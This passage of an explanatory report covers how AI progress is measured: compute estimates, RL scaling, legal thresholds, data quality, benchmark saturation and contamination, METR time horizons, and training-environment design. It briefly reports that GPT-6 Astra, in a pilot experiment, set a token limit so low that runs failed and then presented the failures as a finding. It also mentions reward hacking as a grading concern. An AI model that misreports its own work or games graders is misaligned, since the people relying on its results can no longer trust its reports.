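The existing figures also vary in reliability. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch attaches a 90% confidence interval to each of three grades:

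| Grade | Interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | A developer discloses the chips and the training time |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | A detailed leak, or the size of a known data center |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | The compute of other models with similar capabilities |

Even if an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ were graded "confident", the true value could lie anywhere between about 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷. Errors of this size hardly affect a trend that spans 16 years, but they can easily reverse the order of two rival models.

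Epoch bases some of its speculative compute estimates on models' benchmark scores, so those models can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores. This makes the link between compute and capability hardest to test among closed models, where forecasters most want to use it.

Each figure covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. The total for GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much compute went into RL, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI pretrained a larger model or trained longer in environments.

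### What a compute total leaves out

Better methods let laboratories reach the same capability with less compute. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch's research, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months. At that rate, matching a four-year-old model would take 1/16 to 1/256 of the compute originally used to train it. Compute figures, like parameter counts, should therefore be given with a date.

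Price data support the same conclusion. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. The price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

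Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this, since Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell six times as fast as the price of compute. But they measured the cost of answering questions, which is only indirect evidence about the cost of training. Distillation and longer training of small models, for example, make answers cheaper but use extra training compute. Profit margins also affect prices. Roodman and Bye suggest companies can briefly charge a premium when they are first to reach a level of performance, which would help explain why prices fall fastest at the start.

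Estimates of the decline differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study it cites, the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. The decline is clear, but forecasters have no single rate for converting 2022 compute into 2026 compute.

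OpenAI's newer models have not always used more training compute than its older ones. The company used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes GPT-5 as an exception. Ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would therefore have put GPT-5 behind the older GPT-4.5. Later models returned to the trend, and the forecast in the paper's title seems to have been right, given the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

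Training compute also doesn't include the computation a model does after training. Users of GPT-6 Astra can choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, which changes how many tokens it uses for reasoning. With the same parameters and training run, it scores 43 at the lowest setting and 57 at the highest on the capability index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scores 52 at medium effort and 55 at high, so most of the gain comes between the lowest setting and medium.

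### What RL compute buys

RL further complicates the total, because an operation used for RL does something different from one used for pretraining. This hardly mattered at first, when RL was a small share of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. But the paper also reports that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

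Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether one can predict the results of RL from the compute spent on it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 math problems, from which they held out 1,000 for testing. After every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each held-out problem, and they recorded the average pass rate. Spending more compute meant going through the same training problems more times. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

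R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best combination of methods, which they call ScaleRL. With that value, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

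In the largest experiment, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run that continued to 100,000, and it closely predicted the later results. Three separate runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

However, the ceiling depended on the training method. In one comparison using the same model and math problems, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it removed small mismatches between the software that generated the attempts and the software that learned from them. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when the other parts of ScaleRL were in place, so its effect depends on the rest of the method. Some methods that looked better at low compute fell behind later. For instance, allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The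 amount of compute used for RL therefore predicts the results only when the training method is also known.

Model size also mattered. Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. It overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL makes size unimportant.

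Most training runs may never get near a performance ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that scores usually plateau only at amounts of compute far beyond what most developers can afford. Before then, a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Both made reliable predictions for mathematics up to twice the compute used to fit them. Coding and planning tasks were less predictable because training was noisier. This is a problem for forecasters because much of the demand for environments is for that kind of work.

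Each of these curves holds the model and the set of problems fixed, so they can't show the effect of using better problems or more of them, which is what environment builders sell.

### How much a model can learn from a score

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model information very slowly. He compares how many bits a model can learn per token in each kind of training. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

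In pretraining, the model predicts each token and is then given the correct one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so each token can provide at most about that much information. Once a model has learned a lot about language, most of the information in the next token can be predicted from context, so Ord estimates the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Its parameters could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, which is also about 3 bits per token.

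In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model learns at most one bit, and only after finishing the whole attempt. It gets a full bit only on tasks it solves half the time. On the calendar task, which the model solved in 6 of 64 attempts, each score carries about 0.45 bits because failure was already likely. Ord estimates that a reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, which gives the model less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long agent tasks, he guesses a million tokens or more, which would put the information per operation on the order of a millionth of what pretraining provides.

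Ord gives several reasons why the ratio may matter less than it seems. It compares upper limits, and a model may not learn all the information available in either kind of training. A grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit. Some information is also far more useful than the rest. For example, learning whether a software repair worked is much more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

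Reinforcement learning (RL) for R1-Zero used less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining and gave the model far fewer bits of information, but it turned a text predictor into a model that could reason through difficult problems. Measured only by gains in reasoning, an operation used for RL appeared more valuable than one used for pretraining.

Ord's own explanation is that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at one game, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expects that as laboratories rely more on RL, models will improve more on the subjects they practise than on others. He calls this a hypothesis and offers no experiment to test it. If he is right, the choice of environments would matter more than the total amount of compute used to train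 on them, because a model would get good at few things its environments didn't cover.

Total training compute is a difficult measure to use because it now combines pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), which produce very different gains per unit of compute. Two models with the same total could differ greatly if one laboratory used 5% of its compute for RL and the other used 50%.

### Thresholds in law

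Legal thresholds have the same problem. The EU sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California sets one at 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that some frameworks use 10²³. One of them is the European Commission's guidance of July 2025, which treats that amount as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

These laws treat further training differently. California adds the compute used for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material change to that of the original training run. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modified model if, as a rule of thumb, the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75%, which would have been far below that threshold if another company had carried it out. A rule based on the share of compute can therefore miss a modification that greatly changes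 a model's abilities.

In its projections, Epoch counts models that share a pretraining run as one model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one because R1 is V3 with further training. Epoch acknowledges that some of these variants could be significant in their own right, and that regulators might count each one separately.

Growth also changes what a fixed threshold covers. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is about 94 times the EU's threshold and 9 times California's. In 2025, Epoch projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators would then have to raise the threshold or supervise many models that were no longer near the frontier. By the formula, the pretraining compute of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, falls just under the EU's threshold, but counting attention and post-training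 may well put the total over it. The rules that apply to its developer would thus depend on details of how compute is counted.

### The supply of text

The other factor in the compute formula is the number of training tokens, which rose 110-fold from GPT-3 to V4 Pro. Laboratories can't continue that growth for long with human writing alone. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch estimates the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. V4 Pro's training data already equals about a ninth of that stock.

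At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take roughly 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, about 29 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, the largest run would reach that level in a little over two years. Developers who train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter would run out of text sooner.

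Developers can stretch the supply of training text by reusing it. *q0* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which repeated text was nearly as valuable as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value declined. Mixing a small, specialized collection of text with a large generic one also helps. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* describes more than 2,000 training runs that used such mixtures. Developers could reuse the small collection 15 to 20 times, and the best number of repetitions depended on the collection's size, the compute budget and the size of the model.

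Like a count of environments, a count of training tokens doesn't show how varied or how good the data is. Thirty trillion tokens may all be from unique text or may be ten trillion used three times each, and they may come from textbooks or from spam.

### Measuring the quality of data

DataComp-LM, which Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and colleagues published in 2024, measured the quality of training data by testing models trained on it. In this competition, each team chose text from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens collected from the web, or brought its own, and trained a model on it. The organizers fixed the model's design, the training method and the amount of compute at each of several scales, and used the same 53 tests for every model. Since only the text differed between models at each scale, the better scores had to come from better text.

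The organizers' own best dataset relied on a small model that scored web pages by how much they resembled examples of useful writing. A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens chosen largely in this way, scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 percentage points higher than the best earlier model trained on openly available data. Training it took 40% less compute.

These results show that data quality can have a large effect. However, a dataset's score also depends on the model, the training method and the tests, and changing any of these could change how datasets rank. In the runs on mixtures, the best use of a small collection also changed with the model and the budget. Researchers can't add up the quality of two datasets the way they add up their tokens. A laboratory that keeps its data secret also can't prove to outsiders that the data are good.

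Measuring the effect of environment quality would require the same kind of experiment. Researchers would train copies of one model on two sets of tasks, using the same RL method and compute, and test them on tasks from neither set. Khatri and colleagues instead held the problems fixed and varied the method. Their results show why the method has to stay fixed, because a change in numerical precision alone could be mistaken for a large difference in problem quality.

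### Larger models for a fixed amount of text

When text is scarce, a laboratory with more compute can use it for RL or a larger model. Chinchilla's rule excludes the larger model because it ties the best model size to the amount of text. With 5 trillion tokens, the best model has 250 billion parameters, even if the laboratory has enough compute to train a larger one.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports that this limit disappears if developers can repeat the text. The team, at Q Labs, trained models of different sizes on datasets of fixed size, for different numbers of passes, and fitted an equation for the loss. The equation takes its first three terms from Chinchilla and adds a penalty for overfitting, in which a model memorizes the details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The penalty grows with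 model size and the number of passes. A final term subtracts the gain from ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models or several saved versions of one model.

In earlier experiments of this kind, overfitting eventually made larger models worse. Vegesna and colleagues attribute this to the use of a constant weight decay, a setting that discourages memorizing by pulling the parameters towards zero. They found that the best value rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes over the text. Once they adjusted it, loss kept falling as they added compute, and the best model size kept growing even with the amount of text fixed.

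Their headline figure is extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, where the equation gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule, or nearly two quadrillion across all the models in the ensemble. That compute budget is over 100 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They tested their settings at only up to 16 times the compute used to fit them, and the loss there was within 0.01 of the best value they found. Some of the fits used only 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the amount in the extrapolation. The finding that larger models help when the amount of text is fixed therefore has much better support than the 7,000-fold figure.

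The experiments also measured loss rather than the ability to do a job, and a model of that size would be extremely expensive to run. Laboratories could distill it into a smaller one, but then readers could infer even less from the size of the released model about how its developer made it.

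## Benchmarks and capability indices

Benchmarks test the finished model, so they avoid the difficulty of comparing training methods. A score reflects the result whether a laboratory improved its model with more parameters, more text or better environments. But the score also depends on the test, and most tests stay useful for only a few years.

### From attempts to a score

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 tasks, each based on a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before it was repaired, and tries to fix it without seeing the grader's tests. The tests work as in the calendar example, and the score is the percentage of tasks in which every test passes.

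Even with 500 tasks, chance makes the score too uncertain to rank two models that are one point apart. A score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so the model's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top, which researchers call saturation. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, is partway to saturation. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may explain part of the rise, but if progress continues at this rate, later models will have little room to improve.

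Scores on other hard tests are already at or near the maximum. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A much better model could not score noticeably higher on any of them.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified stopped being a useful measure of frontier coding ability well before any model reached 100%. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

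In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test imports a function named "get_annotation", a name that is not in the task description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A further 5.1% had other problems.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. If that is right and the other tasks are sound, a model with no inside knowledge would score no higher than about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

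Some models had information about the tasks beyond what they were given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

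Researchers call this contamination, which means that the model's training data included test material. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so contamination could in principle produce as large a gain as the whole industry had made in six months.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Such flaws are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest reviews found one benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not judge four others because too little had been disclosed about them.

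### How an index joins benchmarks

Since each benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 requires several of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

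score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose that benchmark A has a difficulty of 140, benchmark B has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.1. The formula gives these scores:

| Model's capability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
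| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

Raising capability from 130 to 150 adds 46 percentage points on A, while raising it from 150 to 170 adds only 22, because A is close to saturation. On B the pattern is reversed. A model tested only on B that scores 50% has a capability of 160, so it ranks above a model tested only on A that scores 73%. A steeper slope makes a benchmark saturate sooner. With a slope of 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty would score 88% instead of 73%.

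Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce models' actual scores. This requires models that have been tested on both A and B, because only their scores show how much harder B is.

Epoch AI's capability index has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 165 is ahead of GPT-5 by three quarters of the distance between those two models. The score doesn't mean the model is 10% better than GPT-5.

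Small differences on the index are not reliable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October 2026. This two-point change is as large as the lead Lee reported, and probably occurred because Epoch updates its estimates as new results arrive.

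A single number also hides differences between subjects. When Lee used only mathematics benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 170. On software engineering benchmarks it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The index assumes one underlying ability, which works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The assumption fails for specialized models, which Epoch warns can be very capable in their own field and still get a low score.

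### Time horizons

A manager can't tell from an index score of 166 which jobs to hand over to a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more concrete measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

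p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter and would be a quarter of the 50% horizon if β were 1. The index uses the same curve, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to do it instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

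Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and gives mixed results on the rest.

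The figures below come from METR, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra and two second-hand accounts. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the figure for GPT-2, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the latest figure from The Information.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
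| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one work week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth per year. Faisal reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year.

METR's tasks saturated too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, even though METR had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. The November update,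 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, which made it possible to measure a horizon of a week.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

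The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from models moving through this range, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

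### Predicting other work

Past time horizons have predicted later ones reasonably well, though the forecasts have tended to be too low. In January 2026, Cotra extended the trend and forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. If a work week is about 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon has reached the upper end of her January range.

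Performance on ordinary work is harder to predict. Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Reviewers graded the results against the standard they expect of an employee, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the first round. The two models were also within about two points of each other on the index, so the index had predicted the tie.

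The index did not predict Epoch AI's November 2026 results. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, but in those results Astra averaged 65% and Fable was 17 points higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

A few tasks can account for even a gap as large as 17 points. The first round had only 11 tasks, so two that one model does perfectly and the other fails completely make a difference of 18 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of professional work, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite poor results in software engineering. The tie on the index may be a fair average of such results,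 but an employer with one kind of work to do also needs to know how the models perform on that work.

A score can depend more on the kind of test than on the model. Fable 5 scored 67.4% on the legal tasks in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completed 15.8% of these projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Besides covering different subjects, the tests are graded differently. Mercor's graders check a list of criteria, while the Remote Labor Index's graders judge whether the whole product is as good as a professional's.

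METR has found a similar drop when people judge an agent's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its own tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people who set the times have no more background than a new employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) extrapolates from index scores to time horizons and gets 80% horizons that are 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare an extrapolation with two companies' own methods, but they are still a good reason not to read "one work week" as a week of any employee's job.

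### Training towards a benchmark

A benchmark task and a training task both consist of an instruction and a grader. They differ only in whether the developer just records the score or also uses it to change the model.

Zapier's AutomationBench is a benchmark, but a laboratory could also train on the same setup as an ordinary training environment. It has 47 simulated apps, and each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, an inbox and spreadsheets, then gives the model a request that an office worker might receive. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the grader checks only the company's data afterwards, not the model's reply.

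Zapier keeps more than 600 evaluation tasks secret, which prevents models from memorizing the answers. But a laboratory can still build its own simulated companies with similar apps, requests and graders. Training a model on these is legitimate, and customers may well want a model that can update sales records. However, the model's score may rise much more than its general ability to do office work.

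In the worked example, the model with a capability of 150 scores 73% on A and 27% on B. If its developer builds environments that resemble B, and the score on B rises to 50% while the score on A stays the same, the model's estimated capability rises by ten points based on B alone and doesn't change based on A. With the difficulties and slopes fixed, the least-squares estimate from both scores is between 157 and 158. One benchmark among 41 would have far less influence on an index, but many of the 41 may share a format, and a laboratory can train for that format.

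Mercor's benchmark is easy to target with this kind of training because the company has published all 480 tasks, their grading criteria and the software that runs them. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced the benchmark in January, the best of eight models scored 24.0%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 67.9% on the legal tasks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the first figure covers three professions and the second covers only one. The cause is also uncertain because models improved at many things in 2026.

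Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models to the benchmark, which they compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. They give this as one of several reasons why benchmark scores have outpaced economic effects. Another is that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. The Epoch results fit both explanations, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

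METR's November update suggests the same thing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither kind of work has an automatic grader, so a laboratory can't easily build training environments for it. The models may instead have struggled because judgment is harder to learn, and these results can't show which explanation is right.

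Practising for a test can also teach general skills, which is a good reply to the charge that developers are merely teaching to the test. A student who works through past exam papers learns some of the subject, and a model that practises in a simulated company has to read instructions, keep track of changes and recover from mistakes, all of which are useful elsewhere. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential growth in time horizons in fields outside software, though from different starting levels. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results, the best score has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, partly because of better software around the models. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and it now uses the model for part of that work.

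Some of the gains carry over, but these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from training that resembled a benchmark, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, data and compute. Measuring that would take a controlled experiment like those DataComp-LM ran for text data, comparing two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on environments resembling the benchmark.

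Training environments will look most effective on the benchmarks that most resemble them. A rising score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a general gain, which is a particular problem for the claim that environments now drive progress. Better evidence comes from tasks that no laboratory has seen and that people grade as a whole. OpenAI cites its GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, but concedes that this takes far more resources than running automatic tests.

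## What makes a training environment good

A training task has to change a model as well as test it, which many good benchmark questions can't do. For example, a mathematics problem that every model fails is useful in a benchmark because it leaves room for progress, but it is useless for training until some model solves it at least once.

### The parts of an environment

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong et al., 2026) defines an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run. The state is everything that can change, such as the files in a project. The actions are what the model can do, the transition rules determine how each action changes the state, and the observations are the part of the state that the model sees. A task adds a goal, any constraints, a starting state and a grader. By this definition, a second bug in the same repository is a new task.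 Taking away the model's ability to run the program creates a new environment, because the model now has to work differently.

The table applies these terms to two of Barber and Denain's examples.

| Part | Code repository | Clone of a spreadsheet program |
|---|---|---|
| State | Files and running programs | Cells, formulas and open menus |
| Actions | Commands and edits to files | Clicks and keystrokes |
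| Observations | The text that each command returns | A screenshot or a structured description of the page |
| Transition rules | The real operating system and programming tools | Code that imitates the original program |
| Typical task | Fix a bug | Make a pivot table of revenue by region |
| Grader | Automated tests | Comparison with a reference solution |

The repository and the spreadsheet clone differ most in their transition rules. The repository runs on real software, so deleting a file has the same effect in training as it would at work. The clone's builder has to recreate the spreadsheet program's behavior, and the model learns a false rule from each mistake. Grading can go wrong in both. A comparison with one reference solution may reject a correct pivot table with a different layout, much as some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working repairs.

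Some environments also contain a simulated person, such as a customer who can restart a phone when the agent suggests it (Jiaxin Zhang, *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, 2026). A simulated customer who misbehaves can ruin an attempt in which the agent did nothing wrong, so one system's developers leave such attempts out of training.

### What builders and buyers look for

Barber and Denain published their interviews with 18 people in January 2026. They spoke to nine and received written answers from the other nine. The interviewees looked for five things in a training environment.

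Their top priority was sound grading, meaning that a model should get a high score only if it does the task. One researcher called robustness against reward hacking "the minimum", and a founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

A task is suitably difficult if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

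They also wanted tasks of varying difficulty. One person suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As the model learns from the easier ones, it becomes able to solve some of the tasks it always failed before. Once it solves a task about 70% of the time, a harder one can replace it.

The tasks in an environment should share skills, so that learning to do one helps with the others. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) offers some evidence that this happens. After RL on coding tasks, a model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified tasks it had never practised rose from 44% to 77%, about as much as on the tasks it had trained on. Those tasks are all repairs to Python projects, so the result is evidence that skills transfer only within one kind of work.

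Realism came up less directly. A founder described coding environments that now include an issue tracker and a code editor alongside the faulty program, because engineers use all of these. A researcher wanted task writers to know how customers use the software.

These criteria are the opinions of interviewees who build, buy or sell environments, and interviews can't measure how much each criterion contributes. The case for suitable difficulty is the easiest to check because it follows from how the training algorithm works.

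### Why difficulty matters

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a training algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still describes it as a prevailing approach. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / sd

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) come from the scores of the whole group. Training makes every token in the attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with a larger change the further A is from zero.

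In the calendar example, 6 of 64 attempts scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Each success gets an advantage of about 3.1 and each failure about −0.3, so the algorithm strongly reinforces each successful attempt and slightly discourages each failed one. If all 64 attempts get the same score, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task.

For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

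P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, but groups of 8 or 16 are also common. The table gives the chance of a mixed group for two group sizes.

| Pass rate | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

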